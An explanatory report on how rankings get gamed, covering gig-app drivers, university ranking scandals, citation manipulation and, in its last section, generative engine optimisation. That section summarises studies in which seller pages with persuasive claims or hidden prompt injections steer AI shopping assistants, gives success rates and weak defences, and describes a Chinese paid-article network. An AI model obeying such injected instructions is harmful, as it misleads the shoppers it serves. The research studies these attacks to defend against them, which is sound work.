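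Songs got shorter as streaming grew. Dan Kopf calculated for Quartz in 2019 that the average song on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American chart, fell from 3 minutes 50 seconds in 2013 to about 3 minutes 30 seconds in 2018. The payment rule could explain the timing, but so could a change in taste.

The 30-second payment rule may have strengthened the trend towards shorter introductions and songs, but it probably didn't start it. In *Drawing Listener Attention in Popular Music* (2018), Hubert Léveillé Gauvin analysed 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015. Instrumental introductions shrank from more than 20 seconds on average to about five, and much of that period came before streaming. He attributes the change to competition for attention, which streaming increases by making it easy to skip. Many hits of the early 1960s also lasted less than three minutes.

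A song with a quick opening may be an improvement for people who dislike long introductions, but play counts can't distinguish it from one that holds listeners for 31 seconds and then bores them.

### How drivers and couriers change what an app can see

Ride-hailing apps raise fares when too few drivers are available, but they can count only drivers who are logged in. In May 2019 the television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, logged off together for a minute or two, several times a night. They logged back on when the fare had risen enough.

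Suppose 30 drivers are waiting for 20 passengers. If 20 of the drivers log off, the app counts only ten drivers for 20 passengers and raises the fare, although every driver is still in the car park. The drivers have to trust one another, because anyone who stays logged in can take the next passenger, and if enough drivers stay logged in, the fare won't rise.

In *Anomalous Supply Shortages from Dynamic Pricing in On-Demand Mobility* (2020), Malte Schröder and colleagues used game theory to work out when drivers would profit from logging off to create a shortage. They then searched fares from 137 locations around the world for matching patterns and found some. Fares alone can't show why drivers logged off, so the study is better evidence that the incentive exists than of how often drivers act on it. Uber has said that the practice is against its rules and not widespread.

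Couriers have gamed location in a similar way. Bloomberg reported in September 2020 that smartphones were hanging in trees outside a Whole Foods shop and an Amazon delivery station near Chicago. Amazon's app used a phone's location to estimate how soon a courier could arrive, and its system offered some short-notice deliveries to the nearest drivers. A phone in a tree could therefore make a driver parked further away appear to be the closest. When some couriers do this, those who honestly wait nearby lose offers to them.

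### Declining orders together

Drivers for DoorDash, an American delivery app, tried to raise their pay through a campaign called #DeclineNow, whose members agreed to turn down orders that paid less than $7. When a driver declines an order, DoorDash offers it to others for slightly more money, so repeated refusals raise what it pays.

Dorothee Sigg, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner modelled the campaign in *Decline Now* (2024). In their model, it always raises average pay across all drivers, but a driver gains by taking part only if drivers do not far outnumber orders.

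To see why, consider a simplified example in which ten orders start at $3 each and ten drivers hold out for $7. Other drivers accept the first offer they receive, which earlier refusals have raised to $4.

| Drivers available | Average pay with no campaign | Average for the ten who hold out | Average for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $2.50 | $5.60 | $4.00 |
| 20 | $1.50 | $0 | $4.00 |

With 12 drivers, the two outside the campaign take two orders, and the ten members share the remaining eight at $7. With 20 drivers, those outside the campaign take every order, so its members earn nothing, even though their campaign still raises average pay from $1.50 to $2. Sigg and her colleagues suggest that drivers organise in shifts, so that fewer of them compete for orders at once.

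This is an example of *algorithmic collective action*, in which people coordinate what they do or what data they provide to change an algorithm's behaviour. Hardt and three colleagues set out a general theory of it in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), asking how large a group must be to influence a system that learns from its users' data.

The group can be small if it uses a signal that is rare elsewhere. Suppose a freelancing platform trains a system to predict people's skills from 10,000 CVs, and 100 people add an unusual symbol to their CVs and list the same skill. If ten other CVs contain the symbol, at least 100 of the 110 CVs with it list that skill, so the system will tend to assign the skill to any later CV with the symbol. The researchers tested this on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform, in more than 2,000 training runs, and found that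 groups of about 1% could control the model's predictions for CVs that carried the signal.

They trained the model themselves, so no company was trying to stop them. A platform that noticed the symbol could delete it from every CV before training. The #DeclineNow tactic is harder to filter out, because the drivers really are refusing the work.

### Do unfair rules justify gaming?

Drivers argue that they use these tactics in response to rules that companies impose on them and do not fully explain. Some deliveries pay less than they cost the driver in fuel, wear and time. Most app drivers are independent contractors, and American law generally gives only employees the right to bargain collectively, although a few states have begun to extend it to ride-hailing drivers. Even without negotiating their rates, drivers can influence the data used to set them.

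Some evidence supports the complaint. In 2025, DoorDash agreed to pay $16.75 million to settle claims by New York's attorney general that it had used customers' tips to cover part of the pay it had guaranteed to workers. Under such a scheme, a courier deciding whether to accept an order could not easily tell how much of the money came from the company.

The argument that unfair treatment by the company excuses gaming is strongest for declining orders. A driver who refuses a $3 delivery because it would lose money is accurately telling the platform what the work costs, which is hardly gaming. Holding out for $7 when $5 would cover the costs is bargaining, and the company can see the refusal. Logging off at an airport hides drivers who are ready to work and raises fares for passengers, who had no part in setting the drivers' pay. Hanging a phone in a tree takes deliveries from other couriers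 who work under the same rules, so unfair treatment by the company does little to excuse it.

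## How do universities and researchers game their rankings?

University rankings don't need machine learning, and their formulas are mostly public. The best-known American ranking is published by U.S. News & World Report. In its 2022 edition, 20% of a university's score came from a survey of administrators at other universities, and 80% from figures the university had collected about itself. A high position attracts students, donors and sometimes public funding, so universities have both a reason and the means to raise these figures.

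### Columbia's figures

Columbia University entered the U.S. News ranking in 18th place in 1988 and had climbed to second by the 2022 edition. Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, doubted the numbers behind the rise. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking* (2022), he compared what Columbia had told U.S. News with what it had published elsewhere.

Most leading universities publish their class sizes on a standard form, but Columbia didn't. Thaddeus therefore copied the enrolment of every relevant course from the university's online directory. He couldn't tell which graduate classes included undergraduates, so he calculated the figures twice, once assuming none of them did and once assuming all of them did.

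| Measure | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | 8.9% | 10.6–12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | at most 96% |
| Faculty who work full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 6 | 8–11 |

These measures made up 13% of the ranking, and every discrepancy favoured Columbia. The class-size estimates are robust. Even if undergraduates had taken every small graduate class and none of the large ones, only 69.1% of classes would have had fewer than 20 students. The student-faculty ratio is weaker evidence against Columbia in particular, because all the top ten universities seemed to leave out graduate students in the same way.

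Another 10% of the score depended on spending per student. Columbia told the government that it spent $3.1 billion on instruction in 2019–20, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its financial statements listed about $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration, plus $1.2 billion for patient care, which did not appear in the government report. Total spending was the same in both documents, so Columbia had apparently counted much of its doctors' work as teaching. Doctors do teach while they treat patients, but Columbia's doctors handled about 3,500 patient visits a year for every medical student.

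The graduation rates were accurate but left out transfer students, as U.S. News's rules required. More than 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates were transfers, and they were less likely to graduate. Including them would have cut the six-year graduation rate from 96% to 92% and moved Columbia from sixth to 26th on that measure. A university can therefore admit transfer students who are less likely to finish, and collect their fees, without hurting its score. Thaddeus suspects that the ranking encouraged Columbia to do this, which would be gaming with accurate figures, but he concedes that cause and effect are hard to prove.

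In September 2022, Columbia's provost admitted that the university had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for its figures on class size and faculty degrees, according to I Love the Upper West Side's *Following Controversy, Columbia Drops to No. 18 on U.S. News List*. Columbia had submitted no data to U.S. News that year, so its drop to 18th doesn't measure how much the errors had helped. Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky-high value of Ivy League* (2022) quotes Thaddeus as saying it would be "ridiculous" to conclude that Columbia was worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley.

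Columbia left the ranking the following year. In 2025 it agreed to pay $9 million to settle a class action by students, subject to a judge's approval (Reuters' *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit over US News* (2025)). It did not formally admit wrongdoing. About 22,000 former students were eligible, and TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025) reports that each would receive about $273 if they all applied.

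### A dean's conviction

The case of Temple University's Fox business school in Philadelphia was fraud. By 2014 the dean, Moshe Porat, and two colleagues had reverse-engineered the U.S. News ranking method, according to the Third Circuit, the federal court that heard his appeal. They then falsified the figures they believed counted, claiming, for example, that every student on the online MBA course had taken the GMAT, a standard admissions test.

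U.S. News ranked the online course first in the country four years in a row, and the part-time MBA rose from 53rd to seventh in three years (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*). The government estimated that the extra students brought in nearly $40 million in tuition. A jury convicted Porat in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and fined him $250,000. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 2023 (Justia's *United States v. Porat* (2023)), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

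Porat still says he is innocent and blames a subordinate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). His lawyers argued that students suffered no economic harm because they got the good education they paid for. But some former students testified that they chose Fox for its ranking, or because they believed employers preferred graduates of highly ranked schools. They were paying partly for the school's reputation, and Fox's rankings fell once the fraud came out.

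### How law schools reorganised themselves

Most responses to rankings are far from criminal. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed staff at American law schools for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and found that the U.S. News ranking had changed how the schools spent their money and what work their employees did.

U.S. News counted the admissions test scores of full-time students, so schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high scores and away from those in financial need. Some placed weaker applicants in part-time programmes, whose scores didn't count, or admitted them as second-year transfers. U.S. News also counted the share of graduates in work, so careers staff spent more time tracking down graduates to ask about jobs and less time advising students. Some schools hired their own unemployed graduates for short periods. Others sent glossy brochures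 to staff at rival schools, who filled in the reputation survey.

Interviews are good evidence of how staff understood their choices, but they may blame a ranking for decisions they would have made anyway. The part-time programmes are stronger evidence, because schools had little other reason to sort students by whether their scores counted. U.S. News closed that loophole in 2009 by including part-time students.

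U.S. News responded to the temporary jobs by giving less weight to jobs that law schools funded themselves. This also hurt honest schools, because U.S. News couldn't easily use employment figures alone to tell a worthwhile fellowship from a job invented for the ranking. Yale, which pays for graduates' fellowships in public-interest law, complained about the change when it left the ranking in November 2022. U.S. News restored full weight to many such fellowships the following year.

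### Why an average is easy to move

International rankings rely more on research. The British magazine Times Higher Education (THE) bases 30% of the total score in its World University Rankings on "research quality". Half of that comes from *citation impact*, the average number of times other papers cite a university's work, adjusted for subject.

A paper that is cited as often as the world average for similar papers scores 1.0. If a university has 200 papers at 1.0 and adds five that score 100 each, its average rises to (200 + 500)/205, or about 3.4, though 98% of its research is no better than before. THE requires at least 1,000 papers over five years, so a real university would need more of these outliers for the same increase.

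| Ordinary papers, each at 1.0 | Papers at 100 | Average | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 5 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The last column shows the score that a quarter of the papers match or exceed. THE uses this as a separate measure, "research strength", and the outliers don't affect it. To change it, a university would have to raise the citations of about a quarter of its papers. But research strength counts for only 5% of the total, while the average counts for 15%, according to Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2027* (2026).

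Outliers can occur without gaming. Thousands of papers may cite a global health study with several hundred authors, one of whom works at a small university. That author did contribute to important research, but the university's citation average is then a poor measure of its other researchers' work.

### The dispute over Indian universities

The Indian Institute of Science (IISc) is widely regarded as India's leading research institution. In the 2027 Times Higher Education (THE) ranking, published in October 2026, it came 64th out of 143 Indian institutions for research quality, Hindustan Times reported.

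| Institution | Research quality score | Position in India |
|---|---|---|
| Saveetha | 95.1 | 1 |
| Graphic Era | 93.6 | 2 |
| Chitkara | 87.1 | 3 |
| Amity, Noida | 76.9 | 12 |
| Galgotias | 67.0 | 23 |
| IISc | 51.5 | 64 |

IISc was still the highest-ranked Indian institution overall, at 254th in the world. Saveetha's lead on research quality was worth about 13 points in the total score, but IISc more than made up for it on the other measures. THE adjusts half of the citation impact measure for a university's country, but that can't explain the order here because all of these institutions are Indian.

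Achal Agrawal, who founded the watchdog India Research Watch, called the results absurd and said many high scorers also had some of the world's highest retraction counts. V. Ramgopal Rao, who runs the private university BITS Pilani, pointed to self-citation and to institutions that require undergraduates to publish. Seven Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) left the ranking in 2020, and BITS Pilani withdrew in January 2026.

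Some of the other evidence against the private universities is weaker. Galgotias had filed 2,297 patent applications by 2024–25 and obtained 24 patents, but some applications may still have been pending, and THE counts patents that cite a university's research, not the applications it files. Financial Express found that graduates of Shoolini University earned about a fifth as much as graduates of IIT Guwahati, which THE ranks well below Shoolini. Salaries reflect which students a university admits and what they study, so they aren't a good test of its research. Galgotias presents its score as a sign of "growing research impact" in a paid press release, NewsVoir's *Galgotias University Rises in Times Higher Education (THE) World Rankings 2026*.

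The scores don't show which universities, if any, manipulated their citations. A better test would be to recalculate the scores without citations from each university's own researchers and its frequent partners, then see which universities fall.

THE had defended its method a year earlier. In *Protecting the integrity of university rankings*, Baty (2025), the magazine's chief global affairs officer, wrote that only a tiny minority of institutions tried to manipulate the data. He said THE already excluded retracted papers and journals that its data supplier had dropped for poor standards. He opposed removing all self-citations because researchers who pioneer a subject often have to build on their own work. He also argued that THE gives little reward for publishing in bulk, since papers per member of staff count for only 5.5% of the total. But when Saveetha rose to the 326–350 band in 2026,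 THE attributed the rise mainly to more publications per member of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Times rankings 2027*.

### What THE plans to change

On 30 September 2026, shortly before releasing its ranking, Times Higher Education (THE) announced changes for the 2028 edition, due in autumn 2027. Its article *Metric modifications will help maintain rankings quality* (2026) describes a cap on self-citations and a change to the research quality measures, which will give less weight to the average and more to the other three measures. Baty conceded that outliers could skew the average at universities with few papers and that the average was vulnerable to active manipulation. THE has not yet set the thresholds and plans to consult on them.

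Giving the average less weight should reduce the effect of outliers, whatever their cause, because a paper with a score of 100 raises the 75th percentile no more than a paper with a score of 2. The change may also redirect gaming. Another measure, "research excellence", counts papers in the most-cited 10% worldwide, so extra citations help most when a paper is just below that cutoff.

The cap on self-citations looks easier to evade, because two universities can agree to cite each other instead of themselves. THE's "research influence" measure may help here, because it gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves important. The measure resembles Google's PageRank, and it has a similar weakness if a group of papers can make one another look important.

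### How researchers inflate their citations

Universities favor researchers with many citations when hiring and promoting, and those citations also raise the university's own rank. In a *citation ring*, researchers agree to cite one another whether or not the work is relevant. If each of 20 members writes five papers a year and cites the other 19 once in each paper, every member gains 95 citations a year.

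Mathematics is particularly easy to game because its papers receive few citations, so a small citation ring can push a paper into the most-cited 1%. Domingo Docampo of the University of Vigo counted each university's papers in that top 1%, and Science magazine reported his results in 2024. From 2008 to 2010, the University of California, Los Angeles, had the most, with 28. In 2021–2023, China Medical University in Taiwan had 95, despite having no mathematics department. Clarivate dropped mathematics from its annual list of highly cited researchers in 2023.

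Researchers can also buy citations. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), a study of the free search engine many universities consult when assessing academics. They invented a researcher, had ChatGPT write 20 papers in his name and put the papers on websites that host unreviewed work. Google Scholar gave him a profile and counted the papers' citations of one another. If each of 20 papers cites the other 19, their author gains 380 citations and an h-index of 19 (19 papers with at least 19 citations each). The team then paid a company about $300 for 50 more citations and received them.

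In an earlier, even easier test in 2012, Emilio Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues put six fake documents on a university website, each citing the same 129 papers by their research group. Google Scholar added 774 citations to the papers' totals.

Both experiments show that a profile can be inflated, but not how many are. They also apply mainly to Google Scholar. THE takes its citations from Scopus, which covers peer-reviewed journals and similar publications, so somebody who wanted to raise a university's rank would have to get false citations into those. (Some authors also hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which may make that easier.)

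*Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) describes a free tool that sorts a researcher's citations by whether they come from the researcher, co-authors, colleagues or outsiders. Alam warns against using the results for hiring or funding, because citations from collaborators are often deserved. The tool would also be poor at catching bought citations, since it would count those sold by strangers as citations from outsiders.

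### The Research Integrity Risk Index

Lokman Meho of the American University of Beirut responded to these problems in 2025 with a ranking of his own. His Research Integrity Risk Index uses three measures:

- the share of a university's papers in journals that the main databases have recently removed for poor standards
- the number of retracted papers per 1,000
- the share of citations that come from the university itself

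The index puts the measures on a common scale, averages them and sorts universities into five tiers, from "red flag" to "low risk". It estimates risk and doesn't establish that anyone has done something wrong.

Critics object most strongly to the use of retractions. Suppose two universities each have 10,000 papers, of which 40 are unsound. If one investigates and gets 20 retracted, it scores 2 retractions per 1,000 papers, while the other ignores the problem and scores 0. A publisher can also retract papers in bulk, as Hindawi did with more than 8,000 in 2023, and universities whose staff had published there would then look worse all at once. The journal measure has a similar problem, because researchers may have chosen a journal that was in good standing at the time. Baty points out that self-citation can be a sign of sustained work on one subject.

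These objections matter more for small differences than for extreme ones. A university that does badly on all three measures is worth investigating even if each result has an innocent explanation. But if governments start to reward low-risk universities, the easiest way for a university to improve its score will be to discourage retractions, and the index would then make the research record worse.

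### Do rankings also make universities better?

Defenders of rankings argue that competition makes universities improve. *Don't follow the leader* (Livan, 2019) cites studies in which hospitals became more productive after showing staff how they compared with one another, and one in which pupils' test results rose for a while. It also cites experiments in which such comparisons backfired when only the best performers received a bonus. Universities competing for a few top places are closer to that situation.

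Rankings can lead the same group of people both to share more of their work and to cheat. According to an account by insiders in Communications of the ACM, SSRN, a website where researchers share papers for free, began emailing authors whose papers were among the ten most downloaded in their subject. Over the next few days, authors uploaded all their other papers, which benefited readers. Later, some had graduate students download their papers continuously or wrote software to do it, and "awful" papers reached the top. SSRN then built a "Fraud Index" based on where and when downloads took place. The insiders call the number of cheats small but non-trivial and give no count, so it is impossible to tell which effect was larger.

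For universities, the evidence of improvement is less direct. U.S. News used to reward selectivity, which encouraged universities to attract applicants they would reject. It later moved weight to graduation rates. A university can raise its rate by giving struggling students more money and teaching, or by passing students who should have failed. Thaddeus predicts that universities will do the latter. Graduation rates would rise in either case, so distinguishing the two would require testing what graduates know.

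The size of the improvement also depends on the ranker's cutoffs. Boston magazine reported in 2014 that Northeastern University had capped many classes at 19 students because U.S. News rewarded classes with fewer than 20. The cap was one of several changes that helped the university rise from 162nd in 1996 to 98th in 2006. It did make those classes slightly smaller, but cutting a class from 20 to 19 matters much more to the score than to the students. Thaddeus gives the extreme example of a university with 90 classes of five students and ten classes of 500. It could report that 90% of its classes were small, although 92% of the places were in the classes of 500.

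### When everyone copies the leaders

A ranking can drift away from merit even if nobody games it. Livan shows this with a simulation of 200 people who choose among 1,000 activities, such as fields of research, over 500 rounds. Each activity has a potential value between 0 and 1, and each person has an ability between 0 and 1 for each activity. A person's payoff from an activity is its potential value multiplied by their ability.

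Suppose a researcher's ability is 0.3 in a fashionable field worth 0.9, and 0.9 in a quieter field worth 0.5. If she earns her ability multiplied by the field's worth, she gets 0.27 in the fashionable field and 0.45 in the quieter one, so she would do better to choose the quieter field.

People are ranked by their total payoff so far. After each round, each person stays in their current activity with a probability equal to their last payoff. Those who don't stay copy somebody ranked above them with probability q, and otherwise pick an activity at random.

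When people mostly copy (q = 0.9), the top ten soon settle on the same activity and the ranking almost stops changing. People who happened to find a valuable activity early stay on top, and others imitate them even when they are more talented at something else. Total payoff is higher than when people mostly choose at random, but those at the bottom eventually get less, and the ranking matches ability less well.

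Livan concludes that paying attention to rankings reduces meritocracy, but his results are slightly more favorable to rankings. The match between rank and people's best ability improves until q reaches about 0.3 and then declines, so a moderate amount of copying helps people find activities in which they excel. The match between rank and average ability across all activities falls steadily as q increases.

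The model may help explain why universities that chase rankings come to resemble one another, but Livan did not test it on real universities. In the model, people can't remember which activities suited them, and they gain just as much from an activity when everyone else is doing it. In real research, a crowded field leaves less for each newcomer to discover, so some imitators would have a reason to return to what they were good at.

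## What changes when a language model does the ranking?

When asked for the best air purifier, an AI assistant names a few products instead of giving a page of links to compare. It usually bases its answer on web pages, so sellers have a reason to influence which pages it finds and how it uses them. *Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) means writing or placing content so that AI assistants cite it or recommend its subject. This isn't always gaming, since a manufacturer that publishes accurate specifications where assistants can find them may improve their answers.

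### From web pages to a recommendation

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. A search engine finds pages that might answer the question, a second program called a reranker keeps the few that look most relevant, and a language model writes an answer from those pages, with citations.

A seller can therefore try to get a page into the small set that the model reads, and can word the page so that the model favours its product. If the page reaches the model for 20% of relevant questions, and the model recommends the product in half of those cases, the page leads to a recommendation for 10% of the questions. Doubling either rate would double the number of recommendations.

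Most academic research covers only the wording. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five studies and found that all assumed the page had already reached the model. Only one queried live assistants, and it restricted them to websites the researchers had set up. In the example above, such studies would report the 50% but not the 20%. Commercial GEO firms work on both getting pages to the model and wording them, and check their results by repeatedly querying live assistants, but they disclose little about their methods.

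### Rewriting pages to suit the model

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, which first appeared in 2023. They rewrote web pages in several ways, such as adding quotations, statistics or citations, and measured how much of the assistant's answer drew on each page. The best methods raised a page's visibility by up to 40%. Repeating keywords, a trick from the 1990s, had little effect.

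More recent tests of the same methods found smaller gains. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model five pages per question and scored each page by its share of the answer, with more weight on the opening sentences. An unaltered page scored about 20, an equal share among five.

| Change to the page | Score with gpt-oss-120b | Score with Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
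| None | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Repeating keywords | 20.5 | 21.7 |
| Adding quotations | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Adding statistics | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| A combination chosen to suit the competing pages | 32.6 | 29.6 |

Adding statistics raised a page's share by about 15% with the first model. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which uses a trained model to select a combination of up to 15 kinds of rewriting based on the rival pages.

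The gains also shrink as competitors adopt the same methods, as Haritz Puerto and colleagues found with a test called C-SEO Bench. The score is a page's share of the answer, so if all five pages behind an answer add statistics, they can't all end up with more than a fifth of it. The method designed by Sourirajan and colleagues lost its advantage most slowly as more competitors optimised their pages, but it can't help everyone either. Like the two applicants competing for one place in the earlier example, each page may have to be rewritten just to keep its position.

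A visibility score can't show whether any of this is gaming. The score can rise when a page adds relevant statistics from a good source, which make the page more useful, but also when a page adds quotations just for show.

### Persuasive pages and commands to the model

Sellers can influence a model's ranking with persuasive content or with instructions. A persuasive page makes claims about the product, leaves out its faults or looks like independent advice. A *prompt injection* is text that a model treats as an instruction even though it is part of the material the model was asked to read. For instance, a page might contain text, invisible to human visitors, that tells AI assistants to rank one product first.

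Persuasion can manipulate a language model's ranking about as well as prompt injection. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 shopping questions about six types of product and collected candidate products and web sources with ChatGPT's shopping tool. They then chose products that were not the best answer and rewrote one source that the seller controlled. For example, a company might ask for a transcription tool that includes single sign-on (one login for all the company's software) in its cheapest plan. The seller's page could falsely claim that the plan includes it, or omit that it doesn't.

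The table shows how often the promoted product reached the model's top three. The figures for manipulation are averages across eight realistic kinds of page, and the last column shows the results with the most effective of the five defences tested.

| Model | Accurate seller page | Manipulated seller page | Manipulated page, with evidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 49.9% |
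| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 73.2% |

With Gemma, a page that compared the product selectively with its rivals succeeded in 84.0% of cases, and a page with instructions for AI assistants succeeded in 76.3%. With Devstral, the page with instructions did better, at 95.5% compared with 91.6% for the selective comparison. Telling the model to disregard instructions in its sources lowered Gemma's average success rate only from 79.6% to 77.4%, and Qwen's rose slightly. Making the model list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking worked better, but the promoted product still succeeded far more often than it did with an accurate page.

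The manipulation did not usually push the best product out of the top three. With Gemma, a best product appeared there in 71.2% of cases with the accurate page and 67.9% with manipulated pages. But the model's first choice failed at least one of the shopper's firm requirements in 75.6% of cases with manipulated pages, up from 16.9%.

These rates apply only when the page is already in the model's input, and a real seller would first have to get the page found. The experiment gave all the text directly to the model, so it did not test whether a live assistant would remove text that human readers can't see.

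Truthful rewriting is harder to defend against. Li and colleagues studied pages that keep the original facts and contain no commands, but change the presentation to match what a model tends to cite. Fact-checking doesn't catch these pages, and a filter that looks for statistics and citations would also catch many good ones. The researchers trained a reranker to place a rewritten page below its original, and gave the model written advice on how to use sources. Together, the two defenses cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the model kept using about 94% of the honest evidence.

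They argue that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than mechanism. Intent doesn't matter under this report's definition of gaming, and an owner can game the ranking with a page on which every sentence is true. But a reranker that learns to prefer original pages over rewritten ones may also demote a page that its owner rewrote for clarity.

### A network of paid articles in China

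*GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of GEO on live assistants. The researchers paid a GEO vendor for two articles about an invented company, then traced the vendor's network starting from the accounts that published them. They searched three Chinese publishing platforms for the names of other clients those accounts promoted, found more accounts, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared titles with another account promoting the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

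This produced 3,755 accounts, of which the researchers analysed 1,985. These had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion (*placements*). The great majority of placements for lesser-known clients advertised ordinary goods and services, such as bicycles, cat food and skincare.

The researchers inferred both the network's membership and the number of placements. Only 11% of the placements named an identified client in the title, and the researchers classified the rest from the title's wording or the account's history. A human checker agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles.

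The check on the accounts is weaker. A human judged 72 accounts and considered 65 of them members. The researchers' rule accepted 60 of those 65, but also five of the seven ordinary accounts. Its precision was 92.3%, but accepting all 72 accounts would have given 90.3%, so the sample is not good evidence that the rule excludes ordinary accounts. The researchers probably missed some members too, because they estimate that they found only about two-thirds of the accounts their method could reach on Bilibili, the main platform.

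The timing of the articles is better evidence of coordination. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that repeatedly used the same titles, and the second account typically posted its copy 32 minutes after the first. If the dates had been random, the typical gap would have been 282 days.

These accounts seem to have few followers (the median on Bilibili was nine), so their articles mostly depend on search engines and assistants to reach readers. As Chinese assistants began to search the web, recommendation lists and similar buying advice grew from 16% of placements on the main group of Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The title of a typical article is a question about which brand of liver tablets is best, and the article ranks the client first.

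### How often did the assistants use the articles?

In October 2026 Tang and colleagues asked nine American and Chinese assistants for recommendations in categories the network promoted. They then tried to trace the 1,580 different cited pages they could still open.

| What counts as a page from the network | Share of cited pages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A network account wrote it | 4.5% | Misses copies on other sites |
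| The above, or a matching title or author name | 7.2% | Misses accounts and titles the search didn't find |
| The above, or any page that names the client | 20% | Includes genuine coverage |

The true share probably lies between the first and last figures, although the first two include a few genuine news articles. Without those articles, the two figures fall to 3.9% and 5.8%.

Wenxin, the assistant from the Chinese search company Baidu, cited the network most, at 18% by the strictest standard. It took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing platform. The researchers conclude that all nine assistants cite the network, but for ChatGPT this is true only by the loosest standard. They also accessed 2024 versions of ChatGPT through a programming interface, so the result is weak evidence about the ChatGPT that people were using in October 2026.

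A second test covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns. Eight assistants named the client in 52% of 334 answers and a leading brand in the same category in 68%. The difference was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the answers covering only 14 categories.

These figures show an association between the campaigns and the recommendations, but they don't measure the campaigns' effect, because nobody knows how often assistants would have named the same brands without the articles. Some clients also have genuine press coverage, and clients that were already doing well in AI answers may have been more willing to keep paying. The questions were based on the titles of the network's own articles, which also favours the clients.

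The clients with the most articles were not the ones recommended most often. The assistants named clients in at least 79% of answers in five categories and at most 17% in four others, and these rates were unrelated to the number of articles. A separate test of 40 clients gave the same result. Assistants named a client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it, compared with 15% of other answers, but popularity could explain this, since a popular brand would tend to have both more pages and more recommendations. The paper's abstract describes the work as demonstrating that paid placement is effective, but its discussion of limitations more accurately calls the results associations rather than effects.

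In one case, a client that makes bicycles appeared in 1,185 placements by 188 accounts, many of which described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. When asked to rank road bikes, Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three attempts. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. The assistants were less easily influenced when a client had an official record against it. When asked whether a stock-advice firm was reliable, they mentioned in 19 of 25 answers that a regulator had penalised it.

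### The broadcast of March 2026

On 15 March 2026, Chinese state television's annual consumer-rights programme showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a nonexistent product as the best in its category within days. Genuine popularity can't explain the result, because the product had no satisfied customers or honest reviews. But a television programme naturally shows the attempt that worked, and this one didn't show how many fail.

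On 30 April, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced a campaign against the misuse of AI applications. The campaign's second bulletin, on 2 September, named malicious marketing through GEO as a form of data poisoning. Chinese law already required advertisements to be identifiable, and a 2024 guide applied this requirement to unlabelled promotional articles. Many of the network's articles would therefore have been unlawful even if they were accurate.

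The network kept publishing after the broadcast. The number of active accounts on Bilibili did not fall, but the titles of their posts changed. Rankings, which the programme had used as its example, fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026.

The bicycle maker's campaign kept its rankings until early September and then replaced most of them within days. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then explained the client's "real" position. This happened around the same time as the regulator's second bulletin, but Tang and colleagues can't tell whether one caused the other. They recommend that platforms look for groups of accounts that post together, because an article's format is much easier to change than the way a network publishes.

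### What happens if everyone keeps rewriting?

Authors can also change their articles repeatedly to suit the model itself, not just in response to outside events as the bicycle maker did. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this over 20 rounds, using documents on six subjects, including shopping, books and news, with 20 questions for each.

The same language model ranked the documents for each question in every round. The researchers then identified the five features that best distinguished the top tenth from the rest, out of 25 such as length, number of citations and variety of vocabulary. A second model rewrote about 29% of the losing documents to make those features more like the winners'. A third model judged the quality of the documents.

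The researchers measured whether the documents most like the winners were also the best ones, using a correlation in which 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation fell for all six subjects between the first round and the last, by 0.068 on average. The drop ranged from 0.018 for books to 0.107 for general web pages.

To check whether any repeated rewriting would have the same effect, they ran a version in which the model changed features chosen at random.

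| Subject | Change when copying winners | Change with random features |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

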